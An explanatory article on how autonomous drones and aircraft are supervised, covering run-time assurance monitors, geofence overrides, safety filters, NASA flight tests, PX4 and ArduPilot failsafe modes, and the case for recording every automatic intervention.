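# Automatic interventions by autonomous aircraft and the recording of every override

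## Human supervision of autonomous aircraft and the kinds of automatic intervention

An autonomous aircraft flies with no pilot aboard, and software does most or all of the steering. Those in service are mainly small drones that deliver parcels, inspect roofs or perform light shows, and manufacturers are also developing air taxis for passengers. A person on the ground usually watches the flight and is responsible for its safety. Separate safety software on board also checks the flight and can change the aircraft's course without anyone's approval. Each such change is an intervention, which means that an automatic safety function makes the aircraft act differently than it otherwise would have.

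People in the field disagree about what "autonomous" means. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of drone regulators, would reserve the word for systems that operate without human intervention, according to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, and many current drones do not meet that definition. AIA, the trade association of the US aerospace industry, uses the word much more broadly, including for flight-control functions on modern airliners that the pilots cannot switch off. An autonomous aircraft usually means one that software flies through its mission while a person supervises to some degree.

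### Who and what takes part in a flight

The autopilot does the most basic work, holding the aircraft's attitude, height and speed by adjusting the motors or control surfaces many times a second. Mission software works out the route and sends the autopilot a stream of commands, such as a new heading or height. Engineers cannot always verify this software fully in advance, especially where it includes a complex controller that learned its behaviour from data.

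A safety monitor runs alongside the unproven function that controls the aircraft. The monitor is a simpler program, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly. It compares the aircraft's position, speed and condition with set limits. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, the monitor can pass the controls to a recovery function, a trusted controller with a narrow task such as turning away from a boundary. This arrangement is called run-time assurance because it keeps the unproven function safe by checking it in flight.

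ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines the C2 link as the data link between the aircraft and the remote pilot station for managing the flight. When this connection fails, a condition called lost link, the aircraft has to continue without help from the ground.

ICAO's glossary defines the remote pilot-in-command as the person charged with the safe conduct of the flight. Many writers call this person the operator, but ICAO uses that word for the person or company that runs the operation. The job is now far removed from flying, and eVTOL News describes the person on the ground as closer to a mission manager, who gives the aircraft its task and does not actively manage its systems. Remote pilots of small drones have rarely had live details such as battery temperature or motor vibration.

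In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone is crossing a town on a route that passes near a hospital helipad. The delivery company has drawn a geofence around the helipad, a virtual boundary stored as coordinates in the drone's memory. Because of an error in its map, the navigation software commands a turn that would take the drone across the boundary. The remote pilot is watching five other drones on the same screen and has not touched the controls of any of them for an hour.

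### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring what the aircraft is doing, choosing a correction and applying it. With a human in the loop, the aircraft waits for that person's input or approval before its next action. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the aircraft acts without waiting. If the human is out of the loop (JARUS writes "off the loop"), nobody monitors or manages the flight while it happens.

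The middle position covers two very different jobs. JARUS has a scale of automation from 0 to 5, which EU Drone Port illustrates with airspeed. At Level 0 the pilot works the throttle by hand with no speed reading. At Level 1 the system shows the speed and its limits, and at Level 2 the pilot commands a speed and the system sets the throttle to match. From Level 3 upwards the system selects the speed. A Level 3 pilot must monitor this continuously, while a Level 4 pilot need not and is alerted only if the speed passes a preset limit. At Level 5 the pilot is not expected to monitor or intervene at all. Level 3 and Level 4 pilots are both on the loop, but only the Level 3 pilot has much chance of noticing a problem that triggers no alarm.

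The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead classifies systems that use artificial intelligence by authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Its March 2024 guidance defines Levels 1 to 3 and their subdivisions. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists all four levels, including Level 0. The loop positions in the last column are only the closest matches to EASA's levels.

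| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not defined | Does not apply |
| 1A and 1B | Helps the person to perceive (1A) or to choose (1B) | Full | In the loop |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | In or on the loop |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial | On the loop |
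| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | On the loop, waiting for an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | Out of the loop |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for supervision. At Level 2, the person can override any action at any time and stays accountable for the operation. At Level 3A, the person can override only where safety or security requires it, and does so in response to an alert. EASA's example of 3A is someone who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, which is close to the situation of the remote pilot near the helipad. If the alert never comes, that pilot's power to override is of little use. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* explains that no human can override the system in flight at Level 3B. But in the same article,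 EASA's Guillaume Soudain insists that people must fully oversee the design phase at every level.

A system's EASA level is fixed and reflects the most the system can do, so a 3A drone remains 3A even while its remote pilot is steering it by hand. The 2024 guidance classifies only systems that contain machine learning. In the helipad example, a learned navigation system would have a level, but a conventional geofence monitor would have none of its own, even though the monitor has final control over where the drone goes.

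Guidance for Level 3 is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which covers operations in which the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft, reports that the draft allows for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. Even fewer people would then be able to see an intervention as it happens. EASA is also proposing formal rules on the trustworthiness of AI.

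### Override, safe mode and handover

Interventions differ in what sets them off, in who or what flies the aircraft afterwards, and in whether anyone can undo them.

| Kind | Usual trigger | Who or what flies afterwards | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A command that would break a safety limit | The recovery function, often for seconds, then the mission software again | Yes, often automatically |
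| Safe mode | A fault or loss, such as lost link, low battery or a failed sensor | A simple pre-planned routine: hold, return or land | Holding and returning, usually; landing, often not |
| Handover | A situation the software cannot resolve, or the remote pilot's decision to take over | The remote pilot | Yes, while the data link works |

An override replaces or alters a command. The safety function checks where each command would take the aircraft, whether it comes from the flight software or a human. For example, if a faulty map leads a delivery drone toward a geofenced helipad, the safety monitor projects the drone's path a few seconds ahead, finds that it crosses the geofence, and substitutes a turn that keeps the drone outside. Once the drone is clear, the mission software resumes with the same faulty map and may well steer toward the helipad again. The drone can then follow the boundary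 through a series of small corrections, while the remote pilot's screen shows only a slightly late delivery.

A safe mode is more drastic, because it abandons the mission. Unlike a road vehicle, an aircraft cannot pull over when something breaks, as Aerospace Testing International points out, so its designers have to choose in advance what it will do. If the delivery drone's monitor has to correct it several times in a row, the designers might have it hover, fly home or land on the spot. None of these is safe everywhere, because the risk depends partly on what is below the aircraft. For example, in 2022 a drone belonging to the delivery company Wing made what Wing called a "precautionary controlled landing" in Browns Plains, Queensland, and came to rest on an overhead power line. In a statement quoted by DroneXL (2022), Wing said a power cut followed in the area two hours later. The company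 gave no cause for the landing in the statement, so the case cannot show whether the decision to land was a good one.

In a handover, the remote pilot takes control from the software. For example, a drone stops at a geofence, an alarm sounds, and the pilot steers it around a helipad before returning control to the software. ICAO uses "handover" to mean passing control from one remote pilot station to another, but for automatic interventions the transfer between software and pilot is the important one. This transfer can fail unnoticed. In June 2020, an Australian remote pilot was taxiing an aircraft back to its hangar after an autonomous flight and moved a switch to leave automatic mode. Australian Aviation's *Drone pilots warned to expect the ‘unexpected’ with UAVs* (2022) reports the investigators' finding that the switch had not fully disengaged the mode, so the aircraft did not respond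 to the pilot's commands. No safety function had intervened, but the pilot briefly assumed they had control while the aircraft was still partly in automatic mode.

One event may include all three kinds of intervention. The monitor overrides the turn at the geofence, the drone goes into a hover after the third correction, and the remote pilot takes over from the hover. Anyone who later wants to explain why the parcel was late, or why the drone came so near the helipad, needs to know each step and their order.

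### Why a supervisor depends on alerts and records

A pilot who is steering can recognise an override because the aircraft does not do what the pilot just told it to do. A supervisor gives no moment-to-moment commands and so has nothing to compare with the aircraft's behaviour. The drone itself generated both the faulty turn near the helipad and the correction that replaced it. Unless the drone reports them, the remote pilot can infer them only from a kink in its track on a crowded screen. A pilot who never saw the event cannot testify about it after the flight, so the only evidence is the intervention record, which stores what the software commanded, what the aircraft did instead, when and why.

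The supervisor is still responsible. In the 2025 NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues call this an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one agent has the authority to act and another answers for the outcome. This creates extra work because the responsible agent has to monitor the one acting. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong writes in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that a person can be formally responsible yet lack the time, information or technical means to control what happens.

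Neogi and colleagues describe a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State of one day's drone deliveries, with five electric vehicles flying 30 missions. One vehicle had a degraded battery that, if nobody noticed, would eventually leave it taking off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers tried basic, full and extended monitoring, and none detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended heavily on who held which information and when the check took place. The agents were computer models, so boredom cannot explain the misses. Neogi and colleagues also dispute the common belief that people are simply bad at monitoring. They note that the old finding behind it concerned passive monitoring, and that better information and better-designed tasks can help.

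On 14 July 2023, a remote pilot launched 500 drones for a light show over Melbourne's Docklands. The pilot soon noticed, by eye and from errors on the ground computer, that many were out of position. The swarm still began its automatic move towards the show area, according to *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. More than 400 drones were lost. *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*, published by Australian Aviation, reports that the software could display the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot did not know this. The investigators drew attention to both active alerting and operators' knowledge of their own systems. Although this was not an override, the same weakness applies to overrides, because supervisors may not benefit from information that the system holds but does not alert them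 to.

### Silent overrides

"Silent override" is a descriptive phrase for an override that the supervising human is not told about or that does not appear in any record. Either failure can happen without the other.

Suppose the helipad drone logs each correction in its memory but sends no alert. The company's engineers find a dozen overrides the next morning, trace them to the faulty map and repair it. With an alert, the remote pilot might have rerouted the drone after the first correction or grounded the others that carried the same map. If the drone instead sends an alert but nothing stores the event, the pilot can respond sensibly at the time, but will have only memory to rely on if the hospital complains a week later. If there is neither an alert nor a record, the flight looks normal and the next drone flies with the same faulty map.

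Not alerting the remote pilot to an override is sometimes a reasonable design choice. A monitor that makes many tiny corrections could send the pilot too many messages, and Neogi and colleagues warn that a supervisor of several aircraft can suffer from too much information as well as too little. A designer might therefore have the monitor announce only large or repeated corrections. This does not justify leaving an override out of the record, because recording it takes none of the pilot's attention. EASA lists alerting, override and recovery, along with training and responsibility, among the parts of a workable human role, and adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The remote pilot near the helipad is on the loop and has the authority to step in, but has no reason to do so without an alert.

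## How a safety monitor overrides an unsafe command

An override that keeps the delivery drone away from the helipad takes several steps, all of which must finish before the drone reaches the geofence. In 2017, ASTM International published a technical standard for building run-time assurance systems. The current edition, F3269-21, dates from 2021.

### The five parts of a run-time assurance system

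ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) divides the work among five parts. In the helipad case they would act roughly in this order:

1. The input manager collects readings from the sensors, checks that they are valid and consistent, and passes only checked data to the other safety components. It might compare the satellite position with the motion that the accelerometers measure.
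2. The complex function, here the navigation software, issues its command to turn towards the helipad.
3. The safety monitor compares the drone's behaviour with its trigger thresholds and selects which part of the system should have control.
4. The switch carries out that selection. It passes on the output of one source at a time, so the navigation software and the recovery function never steer together.
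5. The recovery function brakes the drone or turns it away from the geofence.

Only the complex function is allowed to be unverified. ASTM defines it broadly enough to include both a learned controller and an ordinary commercial autopilot whose maker does not share the source code. The standard also distinguishes the limit, or "predefined bound", from the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. The limit is the geofence itself, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if the navigation software caused the problem. The trigger threshold lies inside the limit and leaves room for the recovery.

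The design is older than the standard. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, traces the design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Lui Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a high-performance controller does the everyday work and a simpler, high-assurance controller takes over when needed. Sha called this "using simplicity to control complexity". A company can update the complex function without repeating most of the certification, but the safety components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

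A human can fill either role in this design. If a pilot replaces the complex function, the monitor checks the pilot's commands. A pilot can also be the recovery function, and test teams often rely on a safety pilot for this. That works less well for a remote pilot watching six drones. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond to an alert, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 45 m in that time.

### Acting while recovery is still possible

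A drone that is 2 m from the helipad geofence and flying towards it at 15 m/s has not yet broken any limit, but no controller can keep it out. Engineers therefore distinguish between two sets of states, where a state is the aircraft's position, speed and anything else that affects its motion. The safe set contains every state that respects the limits. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the recovery function can keep the aircraft within the limits from then on.

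*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, the paper's example, is in the constraint set but not the safe set, since it has not crashed but cannot avoid crashing. A monitor has to intervene before the aircraft leaves the smaller, recoverable set.

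For a drone flying straight at a geofence, the boundary of the recoverable set is a stopping distance:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s, its safety system takes 0.5 s to respond, and it can brake at 4 m/s². It covers 7.5 m during the delay and 28.1 m while braking, so the monitor must act before the remaining distance falls below 35.6 m. The same drone needs only 17.5 m to stop at 10 m/s, but 60 m at 20 m/s. A fixed threshold of 60 m would therefore stop slow drones far too early, and one of 20 m would act too late for fast drones.

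ASTM's 2017 edition divides the 0.5 s delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide, and the time for the recovery function to begin moving the aircraft. The calculation also assumes a steady speed during the delay, so it underestimates the distance if a misbehaving complex function accelerates the drone towards the geofence. At 2 m/s² for that half second, the drone reaches 16 m/s and the distance grows to almost 40 m. Designers then add a margin for wind and for errors in the measured position.

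### Limits computed in advance and manoeuvres projected in flight

The stopping-distance formula is an explicit limit. Engineers derive it before the flight, so the monitor only has to insert the current speed and compare two numbers. This check runs quickly and is easy to verify. But when an aeroplane is banking, climbing and changing speed at once, the recoverable set has many dimensions, and computing its exact shape may be impractical.

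The alternative is for the monitor to simulate a backup manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight, as if the recovery function were taking over at that moment. It checks that the simulated aircraft stays inside every limit and ends in a condition that it can hold safely. For a multirotor drone, that condition might be a hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the simulated aircraft in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) ends by circling at a safe distance from the geofence.

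*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this check as a single number. The number is the lower of two margins: the smallest safety margin at any point of the projected manoeuvre, and the margin by which the aircraft reaches its known safe condition at the end. If it is zero or more, the aircraft can still recover. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets also predicts a collision and then flies a recovery manoeuvre.

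A projection takes more computing than a formula, and its accuracy depends on its model of the aircraft. It can also be too cautious, because it tests only one manoeuvre. A monitor that projects only braking will intervene before a drone runs out of room to brake, even if the drone could still turn away. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots with a system that chooses among several recovery controllers during operation, so the unproven controller can stay in control under a wider range of conditions.

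### Switching and filtering

A switch either leaves the complex function in control or removes it altogether. A safety filter instead changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe. In its usual form, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

choose the command u that minimises (u − u_desired)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h is the safety margin, for example the distance to the geofence in metres, and dh/dt is the rate at which it changes. The constant α sets how quickly the filter lets the aircraft use up the remaining margin. Control engineers call an h that works this way a control barrier function.

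If the software commands the drone's speed directly and the drone is heading straight for the geofence, the margin h shrinks at exactly the commanded speed u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With 20 m left and α = 0.5 per second, the highest allowed speed is 10 m/s. The filter cuts a command of 15 m/s to 10 m/s but leaves a command of 8 m/s alone. With 10 m left, the highest allowed speed is 5 m/s, and the drone slows smoothly as it approaches.

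This simple version is not yet safe for the drone in the stopping-distance example. It first reduces a 15 m/s command at 30 m from the geofence, but the drone needs 35.6 m to stop. To follow the filter's limit from there, the drone would have to brake at 7.5 m/s², nearly twice what it can do. Lowering α to about 0.27 brings the required braking within the drone's ability, but the filter then starts to slow the drone at 56 m from the geofence, even before any allowance for delay. Researchers combine filters with projected backup manoeuvres because a filter has to account for the aircraft's real braking and turning ability.

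Singletary and colleagues tested a safety monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter with a pilot aboard. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. A mixing value of 0 leaves the pilot's command unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it completely, and the value rises as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position, and Guardrails enforced them every time. Singletary and colleagues know of no earlier flights of such a system on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human supplied the dangerous commands, so the flights do not show how the system would handle the much faster and stranger commands that a faulty learned controller might produce.

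*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a filter on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The drone had a straight route through nine cylindrical obstacles, and the filter ran 250 times a second. In three flights, the filter pushed the drone sideways around the obstacles and let it continue towards its goal. Switching to a hover would have ended the trip at the first obstacle. But cameras around the netted flight area measured the drone's position 240 times a second, and a delivery drone over a town doesn't have those cameras.

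Researchers in 2026 still disagree about which approach is better. Singletary and colleagues criticise fail-safe switching because it often sacrifices the task. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) says that filters can also enforce many limits together, while a switch usually handles one or a few. Jäger and colleagues point out that filters can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands. Strong oscillations in roll also appeared in the 2025 fixed-wing simulations, which compared three filter designs near a geofence.

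For a drone with a simple geofence and room to brake, a switch is probably the better choice, because engineers can test its few possible actions thoroughly. A filter makes more sense for an aircraft that must operate close to its limits, but it is harder to supervise because it corrects commands gradually, leaving no obvious moment to trigger an alert or a log entry.

### NASA's flight tests of independent monitors

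NASA has tested the switching design on small drones for years. Its Safeguard system is a geofence monitor that runs on separate hardware from the autopilot. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it, set back from it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power, and the warning boundary lies further in. Both inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes.

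The engineers first left Safeguard disconnected from the controls and flew an octocopter, a drone with eight rotors, repeatedly across a boundary, finding no false alarms or missed detections. They then connected the warning signal to a "bounce" manoeuvre and programmed a flight at 8 m/s into a no-fly zone above a road junction. The drone bounced off the zone, resumed its route, and bounced twice more at lower speeds. In another test, the autopilot did not respond to the warning, as might happen after a failure. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

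Those tests replaced the real final action, cutting the motors, with a landing. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 later flights, two of which ended with a device cutting the power cable in the air. Before the first cut, the operator switched to automatic flight, and the drone surged upwards and then went into an emergency descent without holding its position. It drifted with the wind towards the boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This is stronger evidence that the monitor works than a scripted success, because the fault was unplanned.

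A later NASA project extended the idea from geofences to several hazards at once. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes an octocopter whose extra computers check its condition independently of the commercial autopilot. When the system finds a hazard, it commands one of the autopilot's existing modes, after checking that the mode is available. It also reports the hazard and its response to the remote pilot.

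Ancel, Moore and colleagues list the triggers and responses in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. Priority 1 is the most urgent.

| Hazard | Trigger in the flight tests | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 m position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 s of flight time left | Land immediately | 1 |
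| Geofence | Predicted fall after a total power loss crosses the boundary | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost pilot radio link | Control signal below its minimum pulse length | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle | Less than 15.24 m (50 feet) away | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control | Likelihood of a crash combined with expected harm to people below | None, assigned landing or immediate landing | Depends on the response |

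The team first tested the risk software on the ground with 92 simulated combinations of conditions. The first round exposed a design error, which they corrected. They then made 61 flights in which the system only logged the commands it would have sent, then 54 flights in which its commands reached the autopilot. On one of the later flights, the system twice commanded a hover near a building, then an assigned landing, then an immediate landing. After each of the first three interventions, the pilot got the drone past the hazard and switched the system back on. After the fourth, the pilot left it off, and the drone finished its route on the autopilot alone.

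In the third intervention on that flight, the drone was close to a building and heading over a crowd, so two functions recommended different actions. The system gave the assigned landing priority over the hover. The fourth intervention is harder to judge because the system ordered an immediate landing above a dense crowd, and the drone began to descend. That is sensible if the drone is about to fall anyway, but dangerous if it could have flown clear.

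No one was at risk, because the buildings and crowds existed only in the software. The team left the motors and autopilot undamaged and raised the estimated risk of losing control by assuming a strong wind. The flights therefore give good evidence that the system detects programmed conditions and sends the right command, but much less about how well its risk estimates match real danger in a city.

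### Proving that the Simplex design works

Flight tests can cover only a few of the commands that a learned controller might produce. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, instead used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the Simplex design for any behaviour of the untrusted controller within stated limits. Their proof has three conditions:

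- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for normal flight holds or the recovery function can already take over safely.
- Between two checks by the monitor, the untrusted controller cannot make the aircraft unsafe. If the monitor's condition fails, the aircraft is still in a state that the recovery function can handle.
- From any such state, the recovery function keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies.

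The second condition makes the time between checks part of the safety argument. In one of the three worked examples, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular area. The untrusted controller flies it within an inner circle, and the recovery function turns it back if it enters the surrounding ring. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone covers between two checks plus twice its turning radius. For a drone that has a top speed of 20 m/s, turns at 0.5 radians per second and has its position checked five times a second, that is 84 m, of which 80 m is for the turn. More frequent checks could therefore narrow the ring by less than 4 m, while a tighter turn could narrow it much more.

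The proof requires the monitor's condition for normal flight to hold again before the monitor returns control. The result is strong because it needs no knowledge of how the untrusted controller works, only a limit on its speed. But it depends on the model, which in the circular example leaves out wind and height and treats the measured position as correct. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model behind the guarantee.

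### How monitors fail

The most serious weakness is bad data that the monitor and the complex function share. If a tall building reflects satellite signals and shifts the measured position by 40 m, both may place the drone safely outside the geofence while it is flying over the helipad. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that, in general, a second copy of the same equipment may not help, and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. Young and colleagues gave Safeguard a second position source that used radio transmitters on the ground. The 2020 version compared two GPS sources and cut the power if either failed or if they disagreed too much. That catches a faulty receiver, but nearby buildings can disturb both receivers at once.

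The monitor's geofence comes from map data, which needs to be checked independently even if the monitor runs on its own computer. If the delivery company loads the same faulty map into the navigation software and the monitor, the monitor will not detect the error.

Late triggers come from underestimating the delay or the distance. In the stopping-distance example, a delay of 0.8 s instead of 0.5 s adds 4.5 m. Wind also matters. Geuther and colleagues estimate that the first drone whose power they cut travelled 6.14 m further than a simple calculation of its fall predicted, and the second 3.10 m further. The team had given Safeguard an extra allowance for such effects, but it was too small for the first drone's fall and larger than necessary for the second. Both drones landed inside the boundary, so the remaining margins were sufficient on those days, though they might not be in stronger wind.

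Wider margins lead to more nuisance interventions. ASTM's 2017 edition advises manufacturers to minimise these because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. An unnecessary hover wastes a few seconds, but an unnecessary power cut destroys the drone. On one of NASA's logging-only flights, an estimate of remaining battery life fell below its threshold and the system kept recommending a landing. The team noted that the estimate still needed calibration to represent a fully charged battery and to remove noise. Such errors are a good reason to log a monitor's decisions over many flights before connecting it to the controls.

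Better measurements can reduce unnecessary interventions without making necessary ones too late. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reviews methods that account for errors in the estimated position and reports that better estimates allow a filter to be less cautious. A designer who can reduce the position error from 10 m to 2 m can move the trigger 8 m closer to the geofence without reducing safety.

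Repeated switching occurs when the recovery function returns control and the complex function immediately makes the same mistake. A common remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. For example, the monitor might take over at 40 m from the geofence and return control only at 70 m. This stops rapid switching near the threshold but does not correct the faulty map, so the drone will come back, as it did twice after its first bounce at the road junction in NASA's test. ASTM's 2017 edition treats repeated recoveries on one flight as a possible sign that the complex function is faulty, which is a reason to enter a safe mode after a set number of recoveries.

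Some hazards have no monitor. A geofence monitor, for example, will not detect a crane that appeared last week. Nagarajan and colleagues use the term coverage for the conditions in which the system has both a monitor that can detect the problem and a recovery function that can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid the aircraft to fly in those conditions. NASA's octocopter had a monitor that could detect a failing autopilot, but it lacked an adequate recovery function because the aircraft had no independent flight controller, so the same autopilot had to carry out the recovery. A parachute can partly fill that gap.

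When more monitors are added, their commands can conflict. The ASTM working group requires the safety monitor to settle such conflicts and send the switch a single choice. This requirement does not help when another system on the aircraft acts on its own. On one of the NASA flights, the team expected the monitor to order a hover near a virtual building. Before it did, the autopilot began flying the drone to a landing place, its built-in response to a weak telemetry signal. According to Ancel and colleagues, NASA's tests in 2024 turned to coordinating such independent systems, beginning with the monitor and a system for avoiding other aircraft.

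## How an aircraft enters a safe mode and ends its flight

When the autopilot headed for a landing place before NASA's monitor could act, it was using one of its own safe modes. Autopilots usually have several, from hovering to stopping the motors in the air. The milder ones leave the remote pilot more choices afterwards, but they need more of the aircraft to be working.

### From a hover to a power cut

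| Safe mode | What must still work | Who may be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | Motors, attitude control, a position estimate and enough battery to wait | Other aircraft that need the same airspace |
| Return home | Motors, navigation, a stored home position, enough battery for the trip and a route clear of obstacles | People and aircraft along the route |
| Divert | Motors, navigation, enough battery for a shorter trip and a correct list of landing places | People at a landing place who do not expect an aircraft |
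| Land at once | Motors and control of attitude and descent, plus a position estimate to prevent drifting | People and property directly below |
| Open a parachute | The parachute, its trigger and enough height for it to open | People downwind of an aircraft that nobody can steer |
| Cut the power | The device that stops the motors | Anyone in the area where the aircraft could fall |

Holding position mainly gives the remote pilot time. If the drone near the helipad hovers after its third correction, the pilot can look at the map and decide what to do, but the battery keeps draining. Returning home suits a lost link better than a navigation fault, because the drone has to know where it is to fly back. Diverting to a closer landing place shortens the trip, but someone must have kept the list of landing places up to date. For example, a school playing field may be suitable in August but not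 during a lunch break in term time. Landing immediately avoids the trip but leaves the landing place largely to chance.

Cutting a drone's power keeps it within a smaller area than lowering it by parachute, but makes the impact far more dangerous for anyone there. Suppose a drone is hovering 60 m up in a wind of 8 m/s. Under a parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s, it takes 12 s to come down and drifts 96 m, possibly onto a road. With the power cut and no parachute, it falls for about 3.5 s and hits the ground at roughly 34 m/s, ignoring air resistance.

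A parachute needs height to open. A hovering drone that loses all thrust falls almost 5 m in the first second and almost 20 m in two. Cutting the power without a parachute makes sense only if continued flight would be worse, for example if a runaway drone is heading for an airport.

### How PX4 and ArduPilot choose a response

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots that many drone makers use. Both call an automatic response to a fault a failsafe. Before a flight, the drone's owner can choose the response to many triggers. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the responses by severity, from a warning through hold, return, land and disarm to flight termination. Disarming stops the motors at once. Flight termination switches off all the controllers and moves the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute or put a fixed-wing aircraft into a glide.

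For most triggers, PX4 first holds for a set number of seconds. This gives the remote pilot time to notice the problem and cancel the response by selecting another flight mode, although moving the control sticks has no effect. If a satellite navigation fault clears during the pause, the mission resumes. Once the drone has started to return or land because of that fault, it continues even if the fault clears, so that it doesn't switch back and forth.

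The battery trigger has three levels, which the owner sets as percentages of capacity. PX4's recommended setting returns the drone at the middle level and lands it at the lowest. Because a fixed percentage does not account for distance, that setting also compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home. For example, a drone that cruises at 15 m/s and needs 60 s to climb, descend and land would take 260 s to get home from 3 km away. With a 20% margin, it must turn back when the battery has 312 s left. From 500 m away, it can wait until about 112 s remain.

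This distance check needs an estimate of remaining flight time. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, the owner has to enter the capacity to get that estimate, and the default is blank. Without the estimate, the check never triggers, PX4 gives no warning that it is missing, and only the fixed levels protect the drone.

According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, a low battery triggers a loud buzzer and flashing yellow lights on the drone, and a message at the ground station if the telemetry link is working. A pilot several kilometres away depends on the message, since the buzzer only helps people near the drone.

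When the position estimate fails during automatic flight, PX4 falls back to modes that need less and less information. It first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a home position. If it can't return, it lands, which requires only a local position estimate. With no position estimate at all, a multirotor descends and may drift with the wind. A fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the estimate recovers.

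PX4's ordinary geofence triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it, which is too late for a boundary around a helipad. Version 2.0 adds an inner boundary with its own response. The manual sets the minimum margin for a multirotor at its braking distance, which was 28.1 m in the earlier example of a drone flying at 15 m/s. It also advises leaving extra room for wind, position errors and delays. The owner might have the drone hold at the inner boundary and stop its motors only if it crosses the outer one.

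If two triggers fire together, PX4 carries out the more severe response. For example, if the owner has set the drone to return when it loses the hand controller and to land when it loses the ground station, it lands when it loses both. The result is easy to predict but not always safe, because the drone lands wherever it is, even if it could have flown home.

ArduPilot handles combinations of triggers differently. On a multirotor, the low-battery response does nothing if the drone is already returning or landing. On a fixed-wing aircraft, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a low battery can change the flight mode again after a lost radio signal has changed it. Testing each trigger separately will not reveal such interactions. PX4's developers provide a simulation in which owners can try combinations before flying.

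PX4 blocks flight termination by default, even if the owner has selected it as the geofence response. The block prevents an accidental power cut. But if a company relies on PX4 to open the parachute and forgets to remove the block, the parachute will stay closed when the drone falls. Since version 1.18, PX4 can also monitor a connected parachute system and send the drone home or land it if the parachute reports a fault or disappears from the network.

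### Lost-link procedures

While the link is lost, the remote pilot cannot correct a bad choice by the autopilot. The operating company therefore has to decide before take-off how long the aircraft waits, where and at what height it flies, and what it does if the connection returns.

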